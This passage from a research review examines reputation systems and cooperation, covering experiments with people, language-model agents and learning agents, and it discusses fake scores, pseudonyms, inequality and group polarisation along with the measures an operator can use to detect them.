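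In Hauser's experiment, records sustained cooperation even though nobody could change partners, but Corten's records did not. One difference is that Hauser's participants could punish a low contributor in the smaller game and still contribute to the common pot, whereas in most network experiments a player who stops cooperating hurts cooperators and defectors alike. This suggests that in a marketplace, consequences in small two-party deals may influence how people behave in large shared projects, provided the two are visibly linked.

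However, everybody in Hauser's experiment played both games, whatever their record, whereas in the threshold model of Yue and colleagues reputation decides which game a pair plays. To test this rule on people, an experimenter could keep partners fixed and assign each pair to a high-value or low-value game. The assignment would depend on reputation in some groups and be random in others, with the same overall mix of games. A second pair of conditions could let the gain from cheating grow with the stakes, as it does for a seller of expensive phones.

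Such an experiment could also measure the payoff weight $m$, whose value the simulations assume. Participants earn only money, so if they copied respected neighbours who had earned less than they had, this would show that they give weight to a good reputation as well as to earnings.

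## Testing with language models and learning agents

Researchers can run a population of AI agents many times and remove a different part of the reputation system each time, which few experimenters can do with people. The agents are usually language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. Each agent receives a prompt with the rules of the game and the information it is allowed to have about its partner, and it replies with a move. Other researchers train agents on the game itself with reinforcement learning.

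The results are evidence about systems made of AI agents, not about people. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, had nine language models play a prisoner's dilemma on a fixed lattice where each agent had four neighbours, using Cuesta's payoffs. The models' cooperation rates differed widely. Llama 4, the closest to the human data, cooperated 29% of the time, compared with 37% for people. But its agents differed from one another less than half as much as people did, and they reacted differently to their neighbours' moves. The researchers had chosen Llama 4 because its average fitted best, so the similar average is weak evidence that the model behaves like people.

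### Agents that score one another

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, gave 20 language-model agents a reputation system called RepuNet. After each encounter:

1. Each agent writes a short description of its partner and gives it a score from −1 to 1, taking its earlier opinion into account. It also updates a description of its own reputation.
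2. It decides whether to gossip about the partner, and to whom. The listener rates how credible the gossip is, then revises its opinion of the absent agent.
3. It decides whether to keep a link to the partner for future games. A listener can also cut a link because of gossip.

The language model makes all these decisions, and no set formula determines how a score changes. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme, or played an investment game in which a trustee could break its promise to share the returns. The table gives cooperation rates in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs with GPT-4o mini.

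| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputation scores | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Adding gossip to a system that already had scores gained only two to four percentage points. The figures for gossip without scores are much less certain, with a margin of 34 points in the investment game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the full system also raised cooperation from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

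Ren and colleagues told ten of the 20 agents that they were altruistic and the other ten that they were self-interested. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, criticise this design because it includes altruists from the start. The altruists cannot explain the whole result, since cooperation fell to 9% without the system even though half of the agents were altruists. With the system, the self-interested agents must have cooperated at least 86% of the time, because the altruists alone could have raised average cooperation to only 50%. However, the altruists gave the others somebody worth trusting in the first rounds, so the experiment doesn't show that a population of purely self-interested agents would start to cooperate.

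RepuNet also lets agents choose their partners. Ren and colleagues did not run a version with reputation scores and fixed partners, so their 84-point gain in the prisoner's dilemma is the joint effect of reputation and partner choice.

### A bare record among strangers

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and told every agent to maximise its own points. The four games were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and the one who names the lower price earns more.

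In the reputation condition, agents met a random partner each round and saw that partner's moves from the last three rounds. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8. In a second version, the record also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, so an agent could work out whether a past refusal had been justified. The researchers compared both versions with three other arrangements. In the first, agents played repeatedly with the same partner. In the second, they could hand their move to a mediator whose rules everyone knew, and in the third, they could agree on a contract that attached payments to particular moves. In the table, 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates.

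| Arrangement | Share of the possible joint gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, with the partners' partners shown | 23% |
| Reputation, with only the partner's own moves shown | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

The gap between the two reputation versions is smaller than either version's margin of error, so the evidence that extra information hurt is weak. The gap between reputation and contracts is much larger than the margins of error.

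The payoffs do not explain why reputation did so badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperated lost 1 point and gave its partner 2. Suppose agents refuse any partner who has defected in the last three rounds. A defector then gains 1 point at once and loses at least 1 in each of the next three rounds, if the game lasts that long. The expected loss is at least $0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95$ points, nearly twice the gain. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be stable under all their arrangements, but that universal defection can be stable too.

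The agents punished defection but did not reward cooperation. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. A newcomer therefore had nothing to gain from building a good record. In the reputation games, uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies came up in the models' written reasoning in 58% of cases.

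Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever model earned the most. Models then achieved 99% to 100% of the possible gain with repeated play, mediators or contracts. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation, so we don't know whether competition between models would also improve the results there.

### Gossip that carries a judgement

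Zhu and colleagues found much more cooperation among self-interested agents who could not choose their partners. In their system, ALIGN, agents take turns as donor and recipient in a donation game, and no two agents meet twice. After each decision, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism. Future donors read all the messages before they decide. The table shows the share of decisions in which the donor helped, averaged over five runs of a game with no known last round. Reasoning models, unlike chat models, work through a problem in writing before they answer.

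| Model | Type | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | chat | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | chat | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | chat | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | reasoning | 0% | 69% |

The averages for Gemini and Qwen have standard errors above 20 points, so runs of the same model must have ended very differently. The games were also short. An agent who always helped ended with an image score of 4, so each agent decided only four times whether to help. The experiment therefore shows that gossip can start cooperation among self-interested agents, but not that cooperation would last for hundreds of rounds.

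When the agents knew which round would be the last, the reasoning models mostly defected even with gossip. Game theory predicts this, because agents have no reason to protect their reputations in the last round, and the same logic then applies to each earlier round. Some chat models still kept cooperating. The models, especially the reasoning models, cooperated more when future rewards counted for more. In theory, cooperation can be stable if the weight on the next round's reward is at least $c/b$. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond more closely to incentives and are not inherently less cooperative.

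They also replaced the messages with a single digit, 1 or 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents weren't told what the digits meant. Even when told that 1 was positive and 0 negative, several models cooperated less than with full messages. So the agents needed information about what others had done and a shared idea of good conduct, which the tone of the gossip helped to provide.

### The norm a model applies by default

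If a platform asked a language model to rate its users, the ratings would depend on the norm the model applied. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested which norms models use in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*. They gave 21 models 43,200 short scenarios in which one person helps another or refuses, and asked whether the potential helper should have a good or a bad reputation.

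All but one of the models generally approved of helping a person in good standing and disapproved of refusing. They disagreed about how to judge someone who helped or refused a person in bad standing. Most used a mixture of image scoring and simple standing, and varied in how readily they excused a refusal. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 players who imitate successful strategies while one norm determines everyone's reputation. Each act of cooperation gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up. When players all agreed on each other's reputations, cooperation was about 96% under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. When each player kept a private opinion, cooperation fell almost to zero under Llama 3.3 70B's norm but stayed moderate under norms close to image scoring.

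The researchers also told some models that their judgements could affect other people's choices and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. This moved every model they tested towards image scoring. If reputations are public, the instruction can therefore lower cooperation by replacing a better norm. A designer who uses a language model as a judge should state which refusals to excuse instead of asking it to promote cooperation.

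### Rules that agents learn for themselves

In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) had ten agents play a donation game with a benefit of 0.5 and a cost of 0.3. The computer paired the agents at random, and a fixed network determined whose opinions each agent heard. Without being given a norm, each agent learned simultaneously how to combine its neighbours' opinions with its own, how to revise its opinion of a partner after a game, and when to cooperate.

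Cooperation was highest on a scale-free network, lower on a small-world network and lowest when every agent was linked to every other. It fell considerably without gossip and never emerged when agents could not revise their opinions based on their own games. Gossip mattered much less in RepuNet, perhaps because those agents could also choose their partners.

On the scale-free network, hubs and agents with few links learned different rules. Like agents on the fully connected network, hubs tended to defect against partners they had just cooperated with and to cooperate after mutual defection. Agents with few links cooperated only some of the time after mutual cooperation, but always cooperated otherwise. Song and colleagues explain that hubs hear opinions from all over the population, while agents with few links are more cautious because they depend on local information and their own experience.

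These rules are nearly the reverse of image scoring, so a designer cannot assume that a high score in a learned system means a reliable partner, or that one agent's score means the same as another's. The training also penalised agents for holding opinions far from their neighbours' average, which encouraged them to agree. *Gossip Agents* (2026) extends this work to learners whose communication network changes at every step, because the computer regroups them or they move around.

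### Records, first-hand experience and stakes

In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (October 2026), de Melo, Feng and colleagues compared a partner's reputation with its actual conduct. Models played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. The prompt described the partner as cooperative, competitive or unknown, but the script was generous or exploitative regardless of the description.

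Three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, cooperated 62% of the time with partners described as cooperative and 42% with those described as competitive. They cooperated 91% of the time with partners that behaved generously and 18% with those that behaved exploitatively. The partner's behavior therefore affected cooperation more than three times as much as its reputation did. In the last round against a generous partner, Claude always cooperated, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini's choice depended on the partner's reputation and the emotions it displayed. A test with a known last round can therefore rank models differently from an open-ended one.

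De Melo and colleagues also ran a harmony game, which poses no dilemma because cooperating is always each player's best choice. The reasoning models cooperated every time, but a group of older models that included GPT-4o cooperated only about 60% of the time. Low cooperation by older models in a social dilemma may therefore partly reflect a failure to work out the payoffs. This may also apply to RepuNet, whose main runs used the smaller GPT-4o mini.

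Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, varied whether agents gave up points by being generous. In the basic set-up, eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups spent ten rounds dividing ten points between a member of their own group and a member of the other, then made one-off decisions about further divisions. In one version, the agent had to give all ten points away, as in earlier studies, and in the other it could keep some.

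When giving was free, a group name alone led agents to favour their own side by a median of about 6 points among the 12 models that showed a clear effect. When giving had a cost, the median fell to about 2 points, and what agents had seen during the ten rounds mattered more, adding 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. A reputation test in which giving is free can therefore greatly overstate how much a group name matters.

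Chen also scripted histories in which each group favoured itself, but one member of the agent's own group had been stingy and one outsider generous. Eleven OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, and the four smallest gave more to the stingy insider. Chen describes this as individual reputation overriding the group, but both candidates' records came from how they had treated the agent itself. The test therefore shows that stronger models use first-hand experience, but it is weaker evidence of whether they trust reports from others.

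With GPT-4.1 mini, favouritism per ten points was the same whether the agents divided 4 coins or 100. The prompt's wording mattered more, since rewriting it in plain prose reduced the effect of history on that model from 3.8 points to about zero. The effect persisted under every wording in the nine stronger models.

### Why the results disagree

The three language-model tests of whole reputation systems differ in several ways at once:

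| | RepuNet | CoopEval | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | chosen by the agents | random | random, never the same twice |
| Instructions | half altruistic, half self-interested | maximise own points | maximise own long-term payoff |
| Record | running description and score | moves from the last three rounds | all public messages, each with a tone |
| Models in a population | copies of one | a mixture of six | copies of one |
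| Outcome with reputation | 85–98% cooperation | 23–32% of the possible gain | 60–100% cooperation |

Partner choice probably helps, but ALIGN shows that agents can cooperate without it. In CoopEval, an agent who met a defector could only accept the loss or defect, and the record of its moves did not explain why it had defected. In Gilbert Roberts's simulations, described earlier, image scoring worked far better when donors could turn to somebody else. Letting CoopEval's agents leave their partners might have a similar effect, though Tewolde and colleagues did not test this.

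The strongest evidence concerns the norm, because Zhu and colleagues changed the signal while keeping the game the same. Agents that saw unexplained digits cooperated much less than agents that read messages with a clear judgement. CoopEval's agents saw a list of moves and had to decide for themselves which defections to excuse. They also came from six different models, which are less likely than copies of one model to judge a record in the same way. Pires and colleagues show that models differ most in how they judge conduct towards people with bad reputations.

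Tewolde and colleagues found that reputation worked better when the record covered fewer rounds. Record length cannot fully explain how well reputation works, because ALIGN's agents read every message so far and still cooperated. Agents may be able to use a long record if each entry already contains a judgement, but struggle with a long list of bare moves. Only a test that varies length and format separately could confirm this.

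CoopEval and ALIGN also differ on whether agents cooperate more when the future matters more. ALIGN's agents cooperated more when later rounds counted for more, as theory predicts. In CoopEval's reputation games, agents cooperated less when another round was more likely. They may not have connected their own record with how later partners would treat them.

### Tests that vary the value of an interaction

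None of these tests makes the value of an agent's next interaction depend on its record. Chen varied the cost of giving and the number of coins, but did not offer larger deals to agents with good records. Song and colleagues used two costs in separate experiments. De Melo and colleagues changed the type of game, again regardless of reputation. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) examines whether language models respond to the size of a shared risk or follow a fixed habit. *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) lets eight agents keep, drop and add links, but holds the payoffs constant.

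ALIGN's investment game comes closest to testing reputation when interactions differ in value. Investors choose how much to put in and can read gossip about the recipient, so a trusted agent can attract a larger investment. But because the amount can depend on trust, the experiment can't separate the effect of larger stakes from the effect of trust.

### A protocol for partner choice and stakes

An experiment that separates these effects needs six conditions:

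| | Random partners | Partners chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Records hidden, deal sizes assigned at random | A1 | B1 |
| Records shown, deal sizes assigned at random | A2 | B2 |
| Records shown, deal sizes set by the records | A3 | B3 |

1. Put 20 agents in each population, five from each of four models. Tell all of them to maximise their own points and give them no personalities. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* warns that when copies of one model fill a group, a fixed habit can look the same as a response to the stakes.
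2. Use two donation games in which both players decide at the same time. A small deal costs 1 and gives the partner 3, and a large deal costs 3 and gives 9. A cheat then gains more from a large deal, as the seller of a 700-dollar phone does.
3. Show each candidate's last three moves with the size of each deal. In A3 and B3, allow a large deal only if both partners cooperated in all of their last three moves, and start newcomers on small deals.
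4. Run A3 and B3 first and count the large deals in each round. In the other conditions of the same column, assign the same number of large deals to pairs at random.
5. In B1 to B3, let agents leave a partner after any round and propose to another, who may refuse. In B1, they know only how their own partners have treated them.
6. After each round, continue with probability 0.95, so that games last 20 rounds on average and nobody knows which round is the last.
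7. Before the main runs, have every model play a harmony game, and replace any model that does not cooperate. Repeat A3 and B3 with a second wording of the prompt, and again with a sentence stating which refusals the record should excuse.

An agent that cheats on a large deal saves 3 points but then needs three cooperative moves in small deals to clear its record. If its partners keep cooperating, it earns 2 points instead of 6 in each of those rounds, so it loses 12 points over the three rounds. Self-interested agents who understand the rule should therefore stay honest in A3 and B3. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) notes that nobody knows what models want, so points may not motivate them as money motivates people. One remedy it proposes is to train models to value a fictitious currency.

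The difference between A2 and A1 measures the effect of the record when partners are random, and the difference between A3 and A2 measures the effect of letting the record set the stakes. The same comparisons in the B column show whether either effect changes when agents can choose their partners. Researchers should report cooperation separately for small and large deals, because agents who are honest in small deals and cheat in large ones could go unnoticed in an average.

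Each population counts as one observation. If the standard deviation between populations is 13 points, as in Corten's experiment on people, 24 populations per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect that differs by 15 points between the two columns. The six main conditions would then need 144 populations and about 58,000 decisions, slightly more than the roughly 50,000 that Tewolde and colleagues collected.

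## Checking for faked reputations, inequality and closed groups

Most tests so far evaluate a reputation system by how often people cooperate. That rate can hold steady even if some players fake their records, honest players fall behind, or the population splits into groups that cooperate only among themselves. A designer therefore has to check for these problems separately.

### Paying for a better score

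Antonioni and colleagues tested what happens when people can buy a better reputation. They had 140 students play in groups of 20 with changeable links and Cuesta's payoffs, under which defecting on a cooperator earns 10 points instead of 7. A player's score was the number of times they had cooperated in their last five moves. In four of the seven groups, players could raise the score that others saw by paying 4 points per unit. The change lasted for one round, and nobody could tell a bought score from an earned one.

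Cooperation fell from about 60% to about 50% over 30 rounds, and the option to fake did not significantly change players' true scores. But about 40% of those who could fake bought more than half a point per round on average. These cheaters cooperated less than the others, yet showed scores statistically indistinguishable from those of honest players. Most cheaters aimed for a score of about 3, high enough to stop partners from cutting the link.

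Even after paying for their points, cheaters earned more than honest players and about as much as people in groups where nobody could fake, so in effect the losses from faking fell on the honest players. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything, rose from 0.271 to 0.370. The half-point line between cheaters and the rest is somewhat arbitrary, and people chose whether to cheat, so comparing their earnings doesn't show what an honest player would have gained by switching.

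The payoffs suggest that faking is worthwhile for players with many cooperating partners. Instead of buying a unit of score, a player can earn one by cooperating once more in every five rounds. This costs 3 points per cooperating partner each time, or 0.6 points per round. With $n$ cooperating partners, earning a unit costs $0.6n$ per round, while buying it costs 4, so buying is cheaper once $n$ exceeds 6.7. For a player linked to all 19 others, half of whom cooperate, earning a unit costs about 5.7 points per round. This fits the result of a preliminary session, where a unit cost 9 points and very few players bought any.

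On a platform, this calculation means that a fixed price for faking deters small traders more than large ones. A seller with 1,000 customers saves far more by treating them all badly than a seller with ten does, but may need no more fake reviews to hide it. Penalties for faking should therefore grow with the number of customers.

Lozano, Antonioni and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperation on dynamic networks within an uncertain reputation environment*, used simulations to check whether the pattern depends on small groups and short games. They made half of the agents cheaters, matched the other settings to the experiment, and ran the model for 100 rounds with 20, 500 and 1,000 agents. Cooperation stayed stable, and the average score that agents showed stayed above their true average. However, the agents never respond to payoffs or change type, so the simulation can't show whether honest people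 would start cheating once they saw that cheating brought higher payoffs, which is the main risk in a long-running system.

An operator who looks only at published scores will miss this kind of fraud. In the experiment, displayed scores in groups with faking were slightly higher than true scores in groups without it, but cooperation was no higher. A rise in average ratings without a matching fall in refunds or disputes would be a similar warning. The more direct test is to independently check what happened in a random sample of deals and compare the results with the record.

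### Coming back under a new name

A cheat can also abandon a bad record and start again under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyse a large population in which random pairs play the donation game with $b = 2$ and $c = 1$. In each round, newcomers replace a share $\alpha$ of the players. If nobody can change names, players can sustain cooperation by defecting for one round on anyone who has just cheated. If new names are free, a cheat can gain 1 point by defecting and return in the next round as a newcomer whom everybody trusts.

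Established players can prevent this by making newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who defects in return with probability $q$. The newcomer then gets −1 instead of 1, and the established player gets 2 instead of 1. A player with a new name meets an established player with probability $1-\alpha$ and expects to lose $2q$ there, while a player who kept the old name meets a newcomer with probability $\alpha$ and expects to gain $q$. A new name is therefore worth $2q(1-\alpha) + q\alpha = q(2-\alpha)$ less than an old one. Since a cheat stays for the next round with probability $1-\alpha$, cheating doesn't pay if

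$$q \ge \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)}.$$

If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players have to exploit newcomers in about 58% of the meetings between them. Each time, the pair earns 1 point in total instead of 2, so the average payoff falls from 1 to $1 - \alpha/(2-\alpha) = 0.95$. If a quarter leave each round, it falls to 0.86. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can do substantially better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Some distrust of newcomers is therefore unavoidable when players can freely change their names, and it lowers payoffs most where people come and go quickly.

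Platforms usually limit newcomers to small deals instead, as eBay does. In this model, that is less efficient. Dues take 2 points from the newcomer and reduce the pair's total by 1, whereas shrinking the deal to nothing takes only 1 point from the newcomer and reduces the pair's total by 2. But a marketplace can hardly invite established sellers to cheat new buyers. The model also leaves out a major reason for starting small: newcomers differ in honesty, and a small deal can show what they are like. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, model firms that give a new supplier in a developing country a trial order or pilot project for this reason.

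*Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016) examined how small a first deal should be, using pairs of strangers who played a prisoner's dilemma twice with a fixed total stake divided between the two games. Joint earnings were highest when roughly a third of the stake was in the first game. A smaller first game makes cooperating cost less for cautious people and leaves more to gain later, but if it is too small, cooperating costs so little that it reveals nothing about the partner. Players who could propose the split moved towards the same allocation and earned more than players who had the same split imposed on them.

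The one-third figure comes from games between two people who met only twice, so it doesn't carry over directly to a marketplace, but the reasoning does, and it explains value imbalance. A seller who qualifies for a 700-dollar sale by selling one-dollar SIM cards has risked almost nothing. A marketplace would learn more about a seller by raising sale limits in moderate steps than by watching a long period of trivial sales.

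Entry fees are an alternative, but they work badly when people differ in wealth. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and rich players feel the loss of a given sum only a hundredth as much as poor ones. The fee must then be at least $1/(0.9 \times 0.01) \approx 111$ to deter a rich player from cheating for 1 point. A poor player expects to earn at most 10 points over an average stay, so won't pay it.

Friedman and Resnick therefore propose that an intermediary give each person one pseudonym per community, which they can't replace. Players then trust holders of these pseudonyms and defect on everyone else, and cooperation returns to nearly its full level without anybody revealing who they are. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify a pseudonym without seeing it.

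Free accounts also make it easier to fake ratings. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (Gaur and Sharma, 2011) describes ballot stuffing, in which a group of accounts artificially raises or lowers someone's reputation, and collusion between one buyer and one seller. Its remedies include giving a buyer's own experience more weight as it accumulates and giving less credit for ratings that all come from the same buyer. New sellers in this framework start at the lowest reputation, so a cheat can't improve their standing by returning under a new name.

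Counting different buyers helps only if one person can't easily pose as several. Weighting ratings by value limits value imbalance, but it can also make collusion more effective. Two accomplices who pretend to trade a 700-dollar phone get full credit for a large sale and pay only the platform's commission. If the commission is a flat fee, larger fake sales earn more credit for the same fee. An operator can look for accounts that mostly rate one another, and for sellers whose good ratings come largely from new accounts.

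### Who gains from the extra cooperation

Even when reputation records are accurate, the gains from cooperation can be shared unfairly. Tsvetkova uses the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal payoffs are, and the correlation between players' payoffs and cooperation rates to measure whether those who cooperate more earn more. For example, if two traders cooperate 90% of the time and earn 40 each, while two others cooperate 30% of the time and earn 20 each, the Gini coefficient is 0.17 and the correlation is 1. If the two pairs' payoffs are swapped, the Gini coefficient is still 0.17 but the correlation is −1.

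Her simulation has 100 agents. Some always cooperate, some always defect, and the rest cooperate if enough of their partners did. When the computer reshuffled partners every round, showing agents each other's past conduct reduced the spread of payoffs. When agents could replace defecting partners, showing past conduct sometimes increased the spread, mainly where there were many persistent defectors, because agents shut them out. Under both arrangements, reputation almost always made payoffs match conduct more closely.

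Tsvetkova then reanalysed nine experiments, including Cuesta's, Harrell's and Melamed's, by comparing each condition with records to one without. Where the experimenters matched partners at random, records reduced the spread of payoffs in seven of eight comparisons. Where people chose their partners, records increased it in only ten of 23, which is consistent with no effect. The only significant increase was in Cuesta's experiment, where players without records couldn't identify defectors and so excluded nobody.

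The evidence that cooperators earn more when records are available is weaker. Payoffs matched conduct more closely in six of the eight comparisons with random partners, which could easily be chance. They did so in 12 of 15 comparisons with chosen partners, but Tsvetkova left out eight others from Melamed's experiment, where nearly everybody cooperated, leaving little variation to explain. Her method counts the direction of each difference but not its size. She also included only accurate, objective records, so the results don't contradict the rise in inequality that Antonioni and colleagues found when players could fake their records.

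Frey and van de Rijt (2016), in *Arbitrary Inequality in Reputation Systems*, found that accurate records can create large inequalities between equally honest people. Their 336 participants played in groups of four buyers and four sellers. In each round, one buyer could trust a seller or keep 30 points. If the seller honoured the trust, both received 50 points. If the seller abused it, the buyer got nothing and the seller kept 80 or 100. Buyers saw only their own past deals, those of one other buyer, or everybody's.

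Buyers who saw that a seller had just been honest chose the same seller 59% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Once a seller had been chosen five times in a row, buyers always stayed with that seller. The more information buyers shared, the more trust sellers honoured, but the more unequally buyers distributed their business. When sellers had nothing to gain by cheating, buyers returned to the same one only 17% of the time, so they had been avoiding risk and not just following the crowd.

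Untried sellers have little chance because no buyer has a reason to be the first to try one. A proven seller is worth about 50 points to a buyer, while a stranger who is honest with probability $h$ is worth about $50h$. That is less than 50 unless the stranger is certain to be honest, and less than the 30 points from not trading if $h$ is below 0.6. When two pairs of buyers couldn't see each other's deals, the pairs often settled on different sellers, which suggests that early luck decided who succeeded.

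Tsvetkova's conclusions and these results can both be right because the experiments she analysed limited how many partners people could have and gave both sides the same choice, whereas in Frey and van de Rijt's market one seller could serve every buyer. Their result therefore applies better to software or online retail, and hers to work where each person can take on only a few partners. Her correlation also misses this problem because it leaves out sellers whom nobody chooses, who have no conduct to measure. To detect it, an operator would need to count the newcomers who never get a first deal and compare earnings among people with equally good records.

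A record can also reward wealth instead of generosity. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Reciprocity Can Magnify Inequality* describes experiments by Leor Hackel and Jamil Zaki, who gave some participants 200 points and others 60, and let them share either 20% or 50%. A rich giver who shared 20% gave 40 points, more than the 30 a poor giver gave by sharing 50%. Recipients later gave more back to rich givers than to equally generous poor ones, though they had no strategic reason to.

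In another of these experiments, recipients rated givers from one to five stars. Among givers who never made the generous choice, the rich ones received 0.8 stars more on average. Investors who saw the ratings then chose the highest-rated giver 93% of the time, so a small bias in the ratings became a large difference in income.

### When the record also sets the stakes

A system that gives people with better records larger deals could strengthen both effects, though this is an inference because none of these experiments let a record determine the size of a deal. Suppose Ada and Bo are equally honest sellers, but Ada has made six sales and Bo two because buyers happened to try Ada first. If every sale earns 1 point, Ada has earned three times as much as Bo (6 points to 2). If the first sale earns 1 point, the second 2 and so on, she has earned seven times as much (21 points to 3). If every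 sale after the second also earns 2 points, she has earned less than four times as much (11 points to 3).

Wealth could compound in the same way. Richer people would get better ratings for the same generosity, the ratings would bring them larger deals, and the profits would pay for larger gifts. Rating people by the share they give would reduce this bias, while weighting ratings by the value of each deal would increase it.

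Starting newcomers on small deals might instead help them get noticed. Small first deals limit what a buyer can lose to a stranger, and buyers in Frey and van de Rijt's experiment stopped favouring proven sellers when they had no reason to fear being cheated. But this would work only if buyers want small deals, and someone who needs a 700-dollar phone won't buy a SIM card just to try a new seller.

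An operator could test whether the system magnifies early advantages by giving a random selection of honest newcomers a larger limit at the start. The system does this if they still earn much more than the other newcomers a year later, even though both groups behaved equally well. Researchers could run a similar check in simulation using the high-value and low-value games of Yue and colleagues. Players would start with the same conduct but randomly different reputations, and the simulation would record payoffs as well as cooperation.

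### Groups that cooperate only with themselves

Reputation can divide a population even if nobody starts with any group loyalty. *The rise and fall of cooperation through reputation and group polarization* (Gross and De Dreu, 2019) reports simulations in which agents meet at random and ask others for their opinion of the partner. Each agent weighs an opinion by its relationship with whoever gave it, from −1 to 1. This produces four rules of thumb that the psychologist Fritz Heider described. Agents treat their friends' friends and their enemies' enemies as friends, and their friends' enemies and their enemies' friends as enemies.

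For example, if Ann's relationship with Ben is 0.3 and Ben's with Cat is also 0.3, Ben's opinion adds $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$ to Ann's view of Cat. If Ann knows nothing else about Cat, she cooperates in the model with probability $1/(1 + e^{-0.09/0.2}) = 0.61$. With five friends like Ben, the probability is 0.90. The result is the same if both relationships are $-0.3$, because the product is still positive.

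When all agents used the four rules, the population split into two opposing camps in 93% of runs and formed a single group in the other 7%. Agents who listened only to friends formed many small communities. Adding a few agents who used all four rules merged these communities into larger ones and made the population both more cooperative and more polarised.

The cooperation rate alone can't reveal such a split. In a population of 100 with two equal camps, where everyone cooperates within their own camp and defects against the other, 49% of moves are cooperative. The rate would be almost the same if half the population cooperated with everyone and the other half with no one. Excluding defectors would help in that second case, but the population with two camps has no consistent defectors to exclude.

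Large camps were also fragile. When Gross and De Dreu added agents who always defect and let successful strategies spread, the defectors took over populations that used all four rules. An isolated defector has many enemies, and anyone who shares those enemies takes their dislike of the defector as a reason to trust it. Agents who listened only to friends could resist defectors, but they cooperated little outside their small groups. With $b = 4$ and $c = 1$, the population cycled through small communities, large camps and collapse, and the cycles became faster when agents could remember more relationships. A collapse can therefore follow a period in which cooperation rises and groups become fewer and larger.

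People often do start out with group loyalties, and then it matters whose treatment a record covers. An online experiment published in 2023 placed 1,073 Americans in 40 changeable networks. Participants could send each partner up to 50 units, which the computer doubled, and everyone's reputation was the average amount they had sent over the last three rounds. The researchers compared four kinds of record:

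| What participants saw | Political segregation at the end |
|---|---|
| One overall score, with party hidden | low |
| Party and one overall score | higher |
| Party and a score for treatment of the person's own party only | higher |
| Party and separate scores for treatment of each party | not significantly different from hidden party |

Cooperation was high in all four conditions by the end, and the networks were equally clustered, but these figures don't show that participants in the two middle conditions had sorted themselves by party. When scores covered only treatment of a person's own party, a partner from the other party had to send 14.4 units more than one from the same party to be equally likely to keep the link. A stranger from the other party needed a score 23 points higher, on a scale that went up to 50, to be equally likely to receive a proposal for a new link.

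The researchers thought people might punish members of their own party for being generous to the other side, but participants preferred partners known to treat both parties well. Separate scores therefore gave people a reason to cooperate across party lines. However, the participants were playing for money, and the scores recorded actual conduct. Separate scores might be less effective where partisans write the reviews or see any gain for the other side as a loss. If a platform does not need to show group membership, hiding it is simpler.

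### What to measure besides the cooperation rate

Measuring some of these quantities requires information that only the operator has, such as links between accounts, so outside researchers may have to ask for it.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of records | Check a random sample of deals independently | Published scores are better than actual conduct |
| Price of a fake point | Compare it with the cost of earning the same point honestly | Faking is cheaper, especially for players with many partners |
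| Cheating by new accounts | Compare the defection rate of new and old accounts | New accounts cheat much more often and then disappear |
| Independence of ratings | Count distinct raters and look for accounts that rate one another | A few connected accounts supply most of the good ratings |
| Spread of payoffs | Gini coefficient, with and without the reputation system | It rises when records are introduced |
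| Match between payoff and conduct | Correlation between earnings and actual cooperation | It is near zero or negative |
| Effect of early luck | Compare earnings among equally honest players, and count newcomers who never get a deal | Early choices still explain large gaps much later |
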